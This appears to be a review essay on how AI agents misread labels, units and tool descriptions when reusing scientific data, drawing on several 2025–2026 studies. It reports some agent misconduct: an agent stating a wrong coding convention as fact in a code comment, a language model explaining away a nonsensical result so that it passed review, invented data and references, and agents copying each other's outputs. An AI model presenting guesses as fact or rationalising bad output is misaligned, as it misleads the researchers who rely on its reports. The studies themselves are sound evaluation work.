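Agents' errors are harder to identify when they analyze real scientific datasets than when they analyze files with planted defects, where the experimenter already knows what a correct analysis looks like. With real datasets, an expert usually has to redo the work by hand to find out whether an agent correctly read whatever labels, code and notes the original team left. In *Neurodata Without Boredom*, Zhang and Branson (2026) did this for eight published sets of recordings from mouse brains.

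### Converting eight neuroscience datasets

Neuroscientists often want to pool recordings from different laboratories, but each laboratory arranges its files differently. Zhang and Branson asked agents to convert each dataset to one common layout, so that a standard program could learn to use a mouse's neural activity to predict what the mouse was doing or seeing. For each dataset, the agents received the raw files, the paper, the relevant methods text and the original team's analysis code. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.4 each converted every dataset three times, for a total of 48 runs.

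In early tests, the agents often guessed what a field meant from its name and skipped simple checks, such as whether the number of trials in the data matched the number in the paper. Zhang and Branson therefore wrote a 14-step prompt that told the agents to read the code, data and methods, keep notes, and compare the three sources before converting anything. The errors below happened despite those instructions.

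All 48 runs produced data in the right format. Zhang and Branson checked the number of sessions, trials and neurons, and the prediction program's performance, against their own conversions. Only 11 runs passed every check. Passing is weak evidence of a correct conversion, because badly converted data can still produce good predictions. One Claude Code run averaged brain activity over 750-millisecond steps, which erased much of the detail, and most of the predictions became more accurate than the reference.

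Two people therefore rated the 1,236 individual decisions behind the conversions, about 26 per run. The first rater considered 159 of them (13%) incorrect or concerning, and the second considered 154. The raters agreed on whether a decision was acceptable 90% of the time, but only 95 decisions were incorrect or concerning to both.

Even if each of 26 decisions independently had an 87% chance of being acceptable, only about 3% of runs (0.87^26) would contain no mistakes. Real mistakes tend to cluster, so the true share could be higher.

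Zhang and Branson sorted most of the mistakes into five categories.

| Category | What the agent did | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Kept the wrong trials, neurons or sessions | Codex kept 7%, 9% and 3% of the neurons in one dataset, with a different rule in each run |
| Time resolution | Chose unsuitable time steps | The 750-millisecond averages |
| Processing | Derived a variable by an unsuitable procedure | Claude Code stretched a video record evenly over a session, although the notes with the data explained how to locate the missing frames |
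| Unchecked assumption | Relied on a belief about what the data meant | Claude Code reversed left and right |
| Misleading name | Took a variable's name at face value | Both agents used the side a mouse should have licked as the side it did lick |

The left–right error happened in data from the International Brain Laboratory, a research consortium. A field named `choice` contains 1 if the mouse chose left and −1 if it chose right, the opposite of what most readers would expect. In all three Claude Code runs, the agent assumed that −1 meant left, and in one run it stated this as fact in a code comment. In all three Codex runs, the agent found the convention in the consortium's source code and interpreted the field correctly.

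Checking prediction accuracy can't reveal that the left and right labels are swapped throughout a dataset, because the program should predict the swapped labels just as well as the correct ones. The swap causes harm later, when someone pools the data with correctly labeled recordings.

The last row of the table concerns an experiment in which the mouse had to lick to the left or the right. The fields `bp.R` and `bp.L` seem to record which way it licked, but they record the correct answer for that trial. The actual direction has to come from elsewhere, for example from

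licked right = (right was correct and the mouse succeeded) or (left was correct and the mouse failed).

Four of the six runs used `bp.R` directly. The column looks sensible because the correct side and the chosen side are the same whenever the mouse was right. It is wrong on exactly the trials where the mouse made a mistake, and neuroscientists need those trials to distinguish the brain's response to an instruction from its preparation for a movement. The prediction program again gave no warning, and it scored 4% to 7% higher with the wrong labels than with the reference.

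A clearer name, such as `correct_side_right`, would probably have prevented this error. The metadata is harder to blame for a mistake that all six runs made with data from the Allen Brain Observatory, a public collection of brain recordings. One of its microscopes images up to eight layers of the brain at once and saves each layer under its own "experiment" number, with a shared "session" number. The agents treated each layer as a separate session, although they had all correctly explained the difference between experiments and sessions in their notes.

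The same agent often made different choices in different runs. On more than 20% of the rated points, its best and worst runs were at least one grade apart on a five-grade scale, and on about 5% they were three grades apart. Comparing repeated runs would reveal some of these errors, but not the reversed choices, which Claude Code got wrong every time, or the session error, which both agents made in every run.

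### Standard formats and newer models

Four of the eight datasets used a standard format or came with official software for reading them. Zhang and Branson saw no clear sign that agents did better on these four. One likely reason is that Neurodata Without Borders, the best-known format, provides a table for trials but lets each laboratory name the columns, so a reader still has to work out what `trial_outcome` means. The agents also often bypassed the official software and read the raw files. When a revised prompt made them use the software, their results did not change significantly.

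This is weak evidence against standard formats. With only eight datasets, which also differ in difficulty, a moderate benefit could easily go unnoticed. The formats also help people find and open the files.

Zhang and Branson later repeated the test with Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. The newer models and a prompt revised to address the earlier mistakes each improved the ratings significantly. Opus 5 with the revised prompt did best, with an average of 91% of the decisions in a run rated acceptable. AI judges gave these ratings, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the 87% from the human rater. Some runs still contained errors, and again only 11 of 48 runs with the newer models passed every outcome check.

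One of the Opus 5 failures was visible because a consistency check the agent had written into its own code stopped the full conversion. The agent worked out the cause of the mismatch but ended the session without fixing it or producing any converted data.

### Agents as judges

People can't rate 1,236 decisions for every new dataset, so Zhang and Branson tested whether other agents could. These agent judges rated the original runs using either the human reference solution or only the paper, its code and a description of the task. The table shows how many of the 159 mistakes the first rater found were caught by each judge, and how many of the other 1,077 decisions each judge wrongly flagged.

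| Judge | Mistakes caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Second human rater | 95 (60%) | 59 |
| Claude, with the reference | 114 (72%) | 219 |
| Codex, with the reference | 137 (86%) | 332 |
| Claude, without the reference | 45 (28%) | 87 |
| Codex, without the reference | 89 (56%) | 234 |

With the reference, both judges caught more of the mistakes than the second person did, but they often marked a decision as wrong because it differed superficially from the reference. Using one company's model to judge the other's work did not help.

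The last two rows matter most in practice, because someone reusing a new dataset has no reference solution. Zhang and Branson conclude that judges without one are not much use even as an aid, which may be slightly too harsh. Of the 323 decisions Codex flagged, 89 were mistakes, whereas a random sample of 323 would contain about 42. A scientist with limited time would do better to start with Codex's list than with a random sample, but would miss 44% of the mistakes by checking only that list.

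### Missing values in a survey that lasted 18 years

Many scientists are not allowed to send personal data to a commercial AI service, so they need models that run on their own computers. Nixon, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic coding without the cloud*, tested eight such models on Next Steps, a study that has followed people in England from age 14 to 32. The agents had to turn raw survey files into 102 clean variables across 20 tasks. They received the names and labels of the raw variables, the meaning of every code, and detailed instructions for each task. Nixon and colleagues compared the agents' results with a version that experienced researchers had prepared and checked.

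They counted a categorical variable as correct if at least 95% of its entries matched the reference, and required an almost exact match for quantities. Gemma 4 31B, the best model, produced 99.7% of the variables and got 85.9% right. Ministral 3 14B produced 95.4% but got only 52.6% right. The weaker model therefore delivered nearly everything the researchers had asked for, and the main difference was in whether the contents were correct. (The smallest model, Gemma 4 E4B, produced nothing usable, because it couldn't reliably call its tools in the required format.)

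Nixon and colleagues then ran simple regressions on the agents' datasets. The table shows the estimated difference in income at age 32 between pairs of groups, in pounds, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Comparison | Reference and Gemma 4 31B | Ministral 3 14B |
|---|---|---|
| White and Black African | 54 (−6 to 114) | 165 (106 to 224) |
| In paid work at 19 and not | −39 (−64 to −12) | 11 (−15 to 36) |
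| Male and female | 46 (25 to 67) | 38 (17 to 59) |

In Ministral's dataset, the first difference tripled and became statistically significant, while the second changed sign and was no longer significant. Both changes came from one wrong code. Where the income question did not apply to someone, the agent had written 1, a real income category, instead of −1, the code for a missing value. Its program ran without warnings and the column looked normal. Nixon and colleagues found the error only by comparing the data with the reference cell by cell.

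The agent had a correct codebook, so this was not a metadata defect. The error probably didn't happen every time, because Ministral completed the income task correctly in two of its three runs.

Gemma's perfect match is less impressive than it looks because the regressions used sex, ethnicity, income, body mass index and economic activity, and Gemma had completed the tasks for all five correctly in all three runs. A regression using housing tenure, the participants' own education or their occupational class would have been a harder test, since Gemma never completed the tasks for those variables.

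The models did best on variables that mean much the same everywhere, such as sex and body mass index. They struggled with categories specific to this survey, and no model completed the housing task in any run. Tasks with longer prompts, which mostly meant more metadata, had lower completion rates (a correlation of −0.75). Complicated variables need more description and are also harder to derive, so this correlation doesn't show that metadata confuse the models.

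Missing values caused many of the errors. When Nixon and colleagues excluded them from the comparison, the share of produced variables that were wrong fell from 13.8% to 5.6% for Gemma 4 31B and from 44.9% to 19.5% for Ministral 3 14B. Some of these errors would be harmless in practice. For example, recording a refusal to answer as "not applicable" doesn't affect an analysis that drops both, but recording it as an income does.

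Instructions also affected accuracy. The share of variables Gemma got right fell from 86.2% to 63.1% with a short prompt that only named the required variables and their categories. The codes and labels were the same in both versions, but the short prompt left out decisions that an agent can't look up in a codebook, such as which year's answer to prefer when two conflict.

In a similar case, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026, *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*) asked Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5 to reproduce a published study's 72 estimates of how immigration relates to support for social policy. In the 1996 survey data, a household income of 999,996 meant "no answer", and the original researchers did not explain in the paper or its supplement how they had handled it. They left three other choices undocumented. The agents made different reasonable choices in different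 runs, which changed the number of respondents in an analysis by up to about 1,000.

Given only the description of the methods, Claude Code matched the sign and significance of 69% of the estimates and Codex matched 78%, but they almost never matched the exact figures. With the original code, both reproduced every figure except one, which was misprinted in the paper. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the remaining differences more to documentation than to the agents. The undocumented choices support this explanation, but the agents' success with the code is weaker evidence, because an agent can simply run the original program. It is unclear how well the agents would have followed a complete written description.

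### Twenty-eight incidents in Earth science

The errors described so far come from formal tests. Kuznetsov and colleagues also published a catalogue of 28 incidents from the development and operation of four AI systems that their group built between 2023 and 2026. The systems search archives, analyse climate simulations and answer questions about local climate, using the leading models of their time. The catalogue includes only incidents that the group could trace to a log, a code change or another record.

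Kuznetsov and colleagues present the incidents as examples of kinds of failure and warn readers not to infer rates from them. The records are also uneven. One system had transcripts of 260 turns, while another had little formal logging, so its incidents came from old code and surviving logs.

The catalogue lists incidents by stage of analysis, from finding data to reporting results. The table groups some of them by cause, and a few could fit in more than one row.

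| Cause | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Defective metadata | A false unit; one quantity under three names; a disaster database whose gaps look like an absence of disasters |
| Correct metadata ignored | An agent found the sizes of the grid cells and did not use them |
| Ordinary software faults | Longitudes on the wrong scale; latitude and longitude swapped; saved files that omitted the months they covered; a broken literature search that reported "no relevant documents" |
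| Other causes | Invented data and references; an expired access token; one climate model replaced by another; invalid comparisons |

The precipitation files of one climate model declare a unit that doesn't match the numbers. A developer had worked out a conversion by hand and explained it in a code comment, but the project's history contains two earlier interpretations that contradict each other. Nothing in the data shows which interpretation is right. An agent that trusted the declared unit would get the wrong rainfall, and the error would go unnoticed if the declared and actual units were close enough in size.

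In another of the group's data pipelines, total precipitation has no consistent name or unit. The data store lacks the usual name, so a tool has to add two components. An older helper program still provides the usual name, and an intermediate file uses it again with a different unit. The group has put warnings about this in four places in the documentation, but agents still get it wrong. Giving the quantity one name and one unit would probably work better than adding more documentation.

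The ignored metadata concerned the size of grid cells in an ocean model. To average sea temperature correctly, an analyst has to give large cells more weight than small ones. On an ordinary grid of latitude and longitude, cells shrink towards the poles in proportion to the cosine of the latitude, so the cosine can serve as the weight. This model used an irregular mesh, in which cells at the same latitude can differ in size. Suppose that one cell covers 100 square kilometres at 10 °C and another at the same latitude covers 400 at 20 °C. The correct mean is

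(100 × 10 + 400 × 20) / 500 = 18 °C,

but cosine weights treat the cells equally and give 15 °C. The agent found the file of cell areas and then used the cosine anyway. In this case the answer was acceptable, but only because of the mesh's particular shape. The agent in the river-basin study made much the same mistake with its weighting for land.

The longitude fault lasted about 14 months. Users gave longitudes west of Greenwich as negative numbers, but the climate grid ran from 0 to 360 degrees. The program should have converted Chicago's longitude, about −88, to 272. Instead, it chose the grid cell closest to −88, which was near 0 at the same latitude. A question about Chicago would therefore have returned plausible-looking temperatures from northern Spain, without crashing the program. Kuznetsov and colleagues cite this incident as a reason to declare coordinate conventions more clearly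 in the metadata. That might have helped, but the grid's longitudes already showed the range, and one line of code would have converted the user's number.

In a related fault, conventional software sent latitude and longitude to a biodiversity database in the wrong order for more than two years, so the species lists came from the wrong part of the planet. When someone asked about an inland garden and the list included a deep-sea fish, the language model wrote that the fish "signals proximity to marine systems". Such an absurd result would normally have exposed the fault, but the model's explanation made it sound reasonable, and answers like this repeatedly got past casual review.

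Software can also create defective metadata. One program saved downloaded weather observations under a file name that gave the variable, the years and the region, but not the months. When an agent later asked for the whole year, the program reused a file that covered only June to August, and the summer data became the baseline for comparing several climate models. The message to the agent didn't mention the months either, so the agent couldn't have noticed the error from anything it read.

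### Wrong columns and wrong methods

Some of the incidents involved sound data, correct labels and an unsuitable method. One system estimated future climate change by subtracting a reanalysis, which is a reconstruction of past weather from observations and a model, from a climate model's projection. Write F for the model's future temperature, H for its simulation of the past and R for the reanalysis. Then

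F − R = (F − H) + (H − R).

The first bracket is the change that the model predicts, and the second is the model's own bias. If a model runs 1 degree too warm and predicts 2 degrees of warming, this method gives 3 degrees of warming. The error produced false warming and most of an apparent drying trend, and an outside reviewer was the one who noticed it. Kuznetsov and colleagues want datasets to carry a label stating what they can validly be compared with, as part of a wider set of proposals called AWARE. An agent could also have avoided the error by following the textbook practice of subtracting the model's own simulation of the past.

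Older models more often failed at an earlier stage. In *Automating High Energy Physics Data Analysis with LLM-Powered Agents* (2025), Gendreau-Distler, Ho and colleagues had agents based on Gemini 2.5 Pro prepare particle-collision data 219 times. Of the 93 failures, 41 had all-zero weights and nine used a wrong variable name. The team attributed most failures to too little information about the files' contents. In *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?* (2026), a test on European statistics, silent errors fell from 46 of the 71 programs that ran to 23 of 69, apparently because metadata supplied codes the agents had lacked.

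The benchmark in *Are LLMs Ready for Scientific Discovery?* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, July 2026) tested 15 models on questions about data from five sciences and compared their errors by recording the first one in each wrong answer. A model could misunderstand the question, choose the wrong variables, apply the wrong method, misjudge how variables are related, or draw a conclusion that its analysis didn't support.

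The two weakest models, Llama 3.1-8B and Llama 3.3-70B, often chose the wrong variables in more than 30% of the cases where this error was possible. Stronger models made this error less often. GPT-5.4 mostly failed by using the wrong method, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro more often misjudged the relationships between variables. Errors at these later steps remained common, and GPT-5.4, the best model, answered only 58% of the open-ended questions correctly.

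Recording only the first error may exaggerate this contrast. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of choosing the wrong method on any question. If it picks the wrong variables in 30 questions out of 100, a method error can be recorded only in the other 70, so the expected number is 14. If it picks the wrong variables in only five, the expected number rises to 19, although the model is no worse at choosing methods. Shi, Ren and colleagues divide each count by the number of questions in which that error could occur, but this removes the effect only if that number excludes questions with an earlier error.

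The error analysis also used artificial datasets that document every variable's type, unit and range, and the models answered a single prompt instead of working as agents. The decline in wrong-variable errors therefore shows that stronger models can match a question to well-labelled columns, but not that they will question a misleading label. GPT-5.4 rarely chose the wrong variable in this benchmark, yet in the neuroscience test, Codex running GPT-5.4 mistook `bp.R` for the direction of the lick in two of its three runs.

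## Whether agents are more sensitive to metadata defects than people

A neuroscientist might also mistake `bp.R` for the direction of a lick. Zhang and Branson's test can't show how often that would happen, because the only human conversions were the ones they wrote as the reference standard. To find out whether agents handle defects worse than people, an experimenter has to test both on data with the same metadata defect.

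### What a fair comparison needs

To compare people and agents, an experimenter would take a dataset with sound metadata, make a copy with one planted defect, such as a swapped label, and give each version to separate groups of people and agents. Everyone would get the same question, documentation, software and time. The dataset should be unpublished. In pilot runs for *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026), some agents recalled the published findings of a well-known study instead of analysing its data. An agent that does this can get the expected answer even when the columns are badly labelled.

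*Sensitivity* to a defect is the rise in the error rate that the defect causes:

sensitivity = P(wrong | defect) − P(wrong | no defect).

The table gives made-up results for such an experiment.

| Analysts | Wrong with the clean file | Wrong with the damaged file | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20% | 35% | 15 points |
| Agents | 30% | 40% | 10 points |

In this example, agents make more errors than people with the damaged file, but the defect increases people's errors more. An experimenter who tested only the damaged file would wrongly conclude that agents are more sensitive to the defect.

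Detection needs to be measured separately from accuracy, because analysts can notice a defect and still give a wrong answer, or miss it and guess correctly. The experimenter would count how often each group reports the planted defect and how often it reports a defect in the clean file. Without the second count, an analyst who complains about every file would get a perfect detection score.

The experimenter could also run the test twice, once with the data's creator available to answer questions and once without. This would separate the advantage of being able to ask questions from differences in how well people and agents read the files.

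### The nearest existing test

None of the studies covered here gives people and agents the same damaged dataset. Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, come closest. They gave GPT-5.2-Codex 11 published datasets, each with a yes-or-no question, and asked for an answer from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes). One question was whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to players with darker skin. The team changed each dataset or question in five ways, with 20 runs of each:

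- replacing the column names with `feature1`, `feature2` and so on
- shuffling the existing names among the columns, while leaving the written descriptions unchanged
- adding irrelevant columns
- telling the agent beforehand that the answer was yes
- telling it that the answer was no

The first change, which removes metadata, and the second, which makes it wrong, had little effect on the average score compared with the other changes. On every dataset, the kind of change explained less than 6% of the variance in the agent's scores.

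That percentage sets an upper limit on the effect of shuffled names in the football question. The scores had a standard deviation of 9.8, so their variance was about 96. If one-fifth of the runs average d points away from the rest, they add at least 0.2 × 0.8 × d² to the variance. That contribution must be less than 6% of 96, so d is at most about 6 points. By comparison, the average score fell from 64 to 23 when the team shuffled the values in every column, which destroys any real relationship. The agent therefore probably found the right columns in most runs despite the false names. The low score on shuffled values also suggests that it wasn't just repeating the published answer.

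This is encouraging, but it doesn't measure sensitivity, because the main experiment had no runs with unaltered files and the questions have no agreed answers, so errors can't be counted. A separate analysis used a different agent system and did include unaltered files. In that analysis, shuffled names tended to change the conclusions more than the other alterations did.

Rewolinski and colleagues also scored the reports of 29 human teams who had answered the football question for an earlier study. They judged that 76% of the human reports answered yes, compared with 86% of the agent's runs. With only 29 human reports, a gap of 10 points could easily be due to chance. The human teams worked with the correct column names, so the comparison can't show how they would have handled false ones.

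### Why agents might be more sensitive

Agents may be more sensitive to metadata defects than people because they are further from the people who made the data. Borgman and Groth observe that reuse gets harder as the distance between creator and reuser grows. Kuznetsov and colleagues add the "data creators' advantage", an idea from Pasquetto and colleagues. On this view, people reuse data well partly because they collaborate with its creators and pick up their tacit knowledge, which an agent working alone can't do.

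But asking the creator only helps if the analyst notices a problem, decides to ask and gets a useful answer. Suppose that people notice half of the defects in a dataset, ask about half of those and get a useful answer 40% of the time. Asking would then resolve 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 10%, of the defects. The figure would be higher for a blank unit field, which is easy to notice, and close to zero for a swapped label, which looks complete. Distance from the creator should therefore matter most for missing and ambiguous metadata and least for wrong or stale metadata. Even creators miss wrong labels, as Toker's team found in the original papers on mislabelled samples.

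Many people who reuse data also rely on documents instead of asking the people who produced it. For *What is the real value of omics data?*, Price, Feyertag and colleagues (2024) collected public data on two closely related lines of human kidney cells from eight repositories and filled gaps in the metadata from the associated papers. In the PRIDE repository, for example, every study had an entry for the method of measuring protein quantities, but 45% of the entries were "unknown". Most of the papers gave the method. The team also discarded data with the wrong species or sex, and could recognise a wrong sex label because the original cells came from a female. An agent could look up the same papers, and a language model may well know the origin of such a widely used cell line.

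The other argument is that agents continue when they should stop. The agents in *TrustDABench* almost never refused to answer when a file contained contradictions. Kuznetsov and colleagues believe that people work around a missing or ambiguous description, whereas an agent that assumes a file follows the usual conventions will mishandle the file without warning. They base this on experience with their own systems, not on a comparison with people.

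The known human cases don't settle the question either. The mouse geneticists noticed their sample mix-ups and published what they found. Researchers who miss such errors don't report them, so published accounts make people look more alert than they are. The wrong labels still in the archives are evidence that many people didn't notice them.

### Why agents might be less sensitive

An agent can read a long codebook in seconds and write a script that checks every column. Zhang and Branson chose to test agents on data reuse partly because agents seem to pay attention to details that human readers may skim. Users can also easily give an agent a standing instruction to check every field. When its task was to find errors in a set of hospital records, Opus 5.5 found all 69 that had been planted.

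People, on the other hand, can miss something obvious when they have a different task. Yanai and Lercher (2020), in *A hypothesis is a liability*, gave students a made-up dataset with the body mass index of 1,786 people and their step counts for one day, split into one file for men and one for women. One group of students had to test three hypotheses, such as whether men and women differed in average step count, and say whether they could conclude anything else. The other group only had to say what they concluded from the data. Anyone who plotted steps against body mass index would see a picture of a waving gorilla.

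The odds of finding the gorilla were 4.8 times as high for students without a hypothesis (p = 0.034). The ratio of probabilities is smaller. For example, if 25% of the students with hypotheses had found it, about 62% of the others would have. The comparison included only 33 students, so the true odds ratio could be much smaller or larger. Felin, Koenderink and colleagues (2021), in *The data-hypothesis relationship*, reject the wider claim that hypotheses are a liability, although they agree that bad hypotheses are.

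The gorilla experiment didn't test a metadata defect, because the labels were correct and the oddity was in the values. It is still relevant because one simple plot would have revealed the gorilla, and many of the students who were testing hypotheses never made one. They resemble the agents that answered questions about contradictory files without checking them first. If people and agents both fail because they don't check the data, agents have an advantage, since a single line in a prompt can make them check every time.

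But an agent doesn't always follow the documentation it has read. In *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative*, Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026) repeated a 2016 contest in which statisticians wrote programs to estimate a treatment's effect in each of 7,700 partly simulated datasets. The contestants couldn't see the data and relied on detailed written instructions. The team gave the same instructions to ChatGPT Codex 5.2, which produced 20 programs. Three didn't run, and five of the others made extreme errors. Eight did about as well as middle-ranking entries from the contest, and none matched the best.

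One cause of the extreme errors was that a program ignored what the instructions said about the form of the relationships in the data. The instructions were sound, so the contest compares error rates only when the metadata is good. It suggests that this model started from a higher error rate than specialists who had chosen to compete, so a fair test of sensitivity to metadata defects has to subtract the error rate on clean files. Some of the model's errors would also have been obvious to anyone who glanced at the output, since two programs had typical errors of more than 100 billion standard deviations.

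### How much people disagree without a planted defect

In *Same data, different analysts*, Gould, Fraser and colleagues (2025) recruited 174 teams of ecologists and evolutionary biologists to analyse two unpublished datasets, one on how the number of siblings affects the growth of blue tit chicks and the other on how grass cover affects the number of *Eucalyptus* seedlings. The teams generally found that chicks with more siblings grew less, but their estimates ranged from a large effect to almost none. Most estimates of the effect of grass cover ranged from weakly negative to weakly positive, with some extreme outliers. Neither the teams' methods nor peer reviewers' ratings explained the differences.

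An experimenter who had planted a defect in the seedling data and had no clean control could easily have blamed the defect for this disagreement. The spread also means that a fair test needs many people. If error rates are around 30% and the agents are run so many times that their rates are almost exact, an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference in sensitivity between people and agents would take about 330 people with the clean file and 330 with the damaged one. With Gould's 174 teams, each counted as one analyst and half given each file, the test could reliably detect only differences of about 20 points or more.

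People also pick one reading of an ambiguous description and carry on. *Marital status and risk of cardiovascular disease* reports that a reanalysis of the football study found that teams had interpreted the research question in four different ways, and that it attributed their varied results to the unclear question. In that study, however, the ambiguity was in the research question rather than in a column label.

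How much analysts disagree depends on how disagreement is measured. In one study, 73 teams used the same data to test whether immigration reduces support for social policies. Their estimates were significantly negative in 25% of cases and significantly positive in 17%. But Mathur, Covington and VanderWeele (2023) point out in *Variation across analysts in statistical significance, yet consistently small effect sizes* that 90% of the standardized estimates were close to zero, between −0.037 and 0.037. A comparison of people and agents should therefore count an answer as wrong only if its error is large enough to matter, not because it falls on the other side of a significance threshold.

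### One misreading in a thousand analyses

Even if people and agents were equally sensitive to metadata defects, agents' errors could do more harm if many agents made the same one. Kuznetsov and colleagues warn that an agent can repeat one mistake across a thousand analyses with no colleague to review it.

Suppose that 1,000 analyses use a column with an ambiguous label, and each has a 10% chance of misreading it. The expected number of errors is 1,000 × 0.1 = 100, whether or not the analysts think alike. If they read the label independently, the standard deviation is

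√(1,000 × 0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 9.5,

so the number of errors will nearly always be between 70 and 130. If all of them share one reading, there is a 90% chance of no errors and a 10% chance of 1,000. The standard deviation is then 1,000 × √(0.1 × 0.9) = 300.

Real analysts are somewhere in between. If ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two analyses, the standard deviation is

√(1,000 × 0.1 × 0.9 × (1 + 999ρ)).

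| Correlation, ρ | Expected errors | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 9.5 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 31 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 95 |
| 1 | 100 | 300 |

A correlation of only 0.1 makes the standard deviation ten times as large as it is for independent analysts.

Shared errors make second opinions less useful. If five analysts each have a 10% chance of misreading the label, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least three are wrong is about 0.9%. If they all share one reading, the chance stays at 10%, and a wrong vote looks reassuring because it is unanimous. Shared errors are easier to find by checking analyses against the truth, because a single check exposes them. With independent errors, an auditor who checks 20 of the 1,000 analyses has an 88% chance of finding at least one.

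### Whether agents make the same mistakes

Agents often make similar choices, especially if they run on the same model. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) had 150 Claude Code agents test six hypotheses about trading in an American stock fund, following the design of an earlier study with 164 human teams. All 150 agents estimated a straight-line trend. 58% of the human teams used relative changes, which no agent did. Gao and Xiao note that the wording of their instructions may have favoured a trend.

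The agents' choice of measure depended heavily on the model they ran. To measure how efficient the market was, 87% of the agents running Sonnet 4.6 used autocorrelation, while every agent running Opus 4.6 used the variance ratio.

Another hypothesis concerned trading volume, which can mean the number of shares traded or their value in dollars. The typical estimate was a fall of 4.6% a year for shares and a rise of 6.1% for dollars. Of the 150 Claude agents, 60 chose shares, compared with 34 of the 35 Codex agents to which Gao and Xiao gave the task. A scientist who ran only Codex would see almost all the agents agree and might never learn that "volume" could also mean dollar value, which gave the opposite result.

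Alizadeh and colleagues found some similarity even between agents from different companies. They used the Jaccard index to measure how much the choices behind each pair of statistical models overlapped. The table shows the median for each kind of pair.

| Pair | Median overlap |
|---|---|
| Codex and Codex | 0.70 |
| Claude Code and Codex | 0.55 |
| Claude Code and Claude Code | about 0.45 |
| Human and human | about 0.45 |
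| Human and Codex | 0.45 |
| Human and Claude Code | 0.38 |

Codex's analyses varied much less than the human teams' did, but Claude Code's varied about as much as the human teams'. Using a second company's agent alongside Codex would therefore add some variety, though less than adding a human team would.

Other studies also found that agents differ from run to run, as they did with the undocumented income code in Alizadeh and colleagues' reproduction test. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026), programs written by language models broke ties between records in different ways, which changed which records counted as first. Bertran and colleagues ran four models nearly 5,000 times on three datasets and told them exactly what quantity to estimate. On a question about television news and political views, runs that passed an automated check still produced effects in opposite directions.

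Most of these are defensible choices, so they give only indirect evidence about errors. The neuroscience conversions give more direct evidence, but it is mixed. Only Claude Code reversed left and right, and it did so in every run, as one would expect if each model always interpreted the data the same way. However, both agents misread `bp.R` in some runs and not in others. Three runs per agent are too few to estimate ρ from either result.

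Agents can also copy errors from each other. In Gao and Xiao's trial runs, agents found and copied other agents' outputs until the researchers isolated them. The researchers later showed each agent the five top-rated reports. Of the agents that had used autocorrelation to measure market efficiency, 71% switched to the measure in those reports, apparently by imitation. Written reviews from other agents had hardly reduced the disagreement. If a top-rated report had relied on a misread column, that error could have spread in the same way.

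People's errors aren't fully independent either. A single codebook with reversed coding led to errors in several papers on personality and politics, and one outdated website supplied the gene annotations for thousands of other papers. Agents that use the same codebook or website can make those errors too, whichever model they run on.

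## Incomplete and inaccurate tool descriptions as a source of silent error

Many agents also share the same tool description, so if a developer leaves out a unit, every agent that connects to the tool has to guess it. *Silent misspecification* is an honest but incomplete or false description of a tool or schema that leads an agent to make a valid call with the wrong meaning. The agent follows the description or fills a gap in it with a reasonable guess, and no software reports an error.

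### One tool call, step by step

*Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how an AI agent usually calls a tool. The agent's software adds the name, description and input schema of each available tool to the model's context, along with the user's question. The model selects a tool and fills in the arguments. The software runs the call and adds the result to the context, and the model interprets it.

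Suppose a research institute offers agents a tool named `climate_mean`, described as "Returns the mean of a climate variable for a region and period". It takes a variable, start and end dates, and the region's latitude and longitude limits. The table gives one fact that could be missing at each step.

| Step | Missing fact | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Load the description | The version of the tool it describes | The agent expects corrected data, but the tool now returns raw data |
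| Select a tool | Whether the values are observations or simulations | The agent uses a simulation to find out how hot last July was |
| Fill in the arguments | Whether the period includes the end date | A request for 1 to 31 July leaves out the 31st |
| Receive the result | The unit or baseline | The tool returns 0.6 degrees above the 1961–1990 average, and the agent reports it as above the 1991–2020 average |
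| Interpret the result | The meaning of an empty result | The agent reports that there were no heatwaves, when the archive has no data for that year |

The description also leaves out the tool's longitude convention. Suppose its grid has columns one degree wide, centred at 0.5, 1.5 and so on up to 359.5 degrees east, with no negative longitudes. A user asks for the average July temperature of the British Isles, from 10° west to 2° east. The agent enters −10 and 2, a common way to write those limits, and the tool averages every column between the two numbers.

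The region covers 12 columns. Ten of them are west of Greenwich, where this grid's longitudes run from 350.5 to 359.5, so the tool leaves them out. The remaining two cover eastern England and part of the North Sea. If the western columns average 14 °C and the eastern ones 17 °C, the correct mean is

(10 × 14 + 2 × 17) / 12 = 14.5 °C,

but the tool returns 17 °C, which is plausible for July. The same omission has different effects elsewhere.

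| Region | Limits entered | Columns used | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 6 to 15 | 9 of 9 | Correct |
| British Isles | −10 to 2 | 2 of 12 | Plausible but wrong |
| Ireland | −10 to −6 | 0 of 4 | Empty |

A developer who tested the tool only on Germany would not discover the problem. Adding "longitudes run from 0 to 360" to the description would probably prevent it. The developer could also set a minimum of 0 in the input schema and have the tool enforce it, so that −10 would produce an error message instead of failing silently.

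### Zero results, and too many

Real services produce both kinds of wrong result. In *SilentProbe*, Ye and Dang (2026) sent four requests to a commercial service that filters records by seniority and company size. Every reply had the standard success code and no error message.

| Seniority | Number of employees | Results |
|---|---|---|
| `vp` | `51,200` | 28,417 |
| `vice_president` | `51,200` | 0 |
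| `vp` | `51-200` | 160,884 |
| `vp` | Left out | 160,884 |

The first request is correct. The second returns zero because the service uses the term `vp`, but a user would naturally conclude that no vice-presidents matched. The third returns a count almost six times too large. The count is the same as with no range, so the service evidently ignored the range because it had a hyphen instead of a comma. A description that listed the accepted terms and formats would let an agent avoid both errors.

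Hasan and colleagues found a similar problem in a tool for historical stock prices. It returned nothing when the start and end dates were the same, because it requires a range of at least one day. In their improved description, they also advise setting the end date a day later than expected, because the tool otherwise stops at the previous day's closing price.

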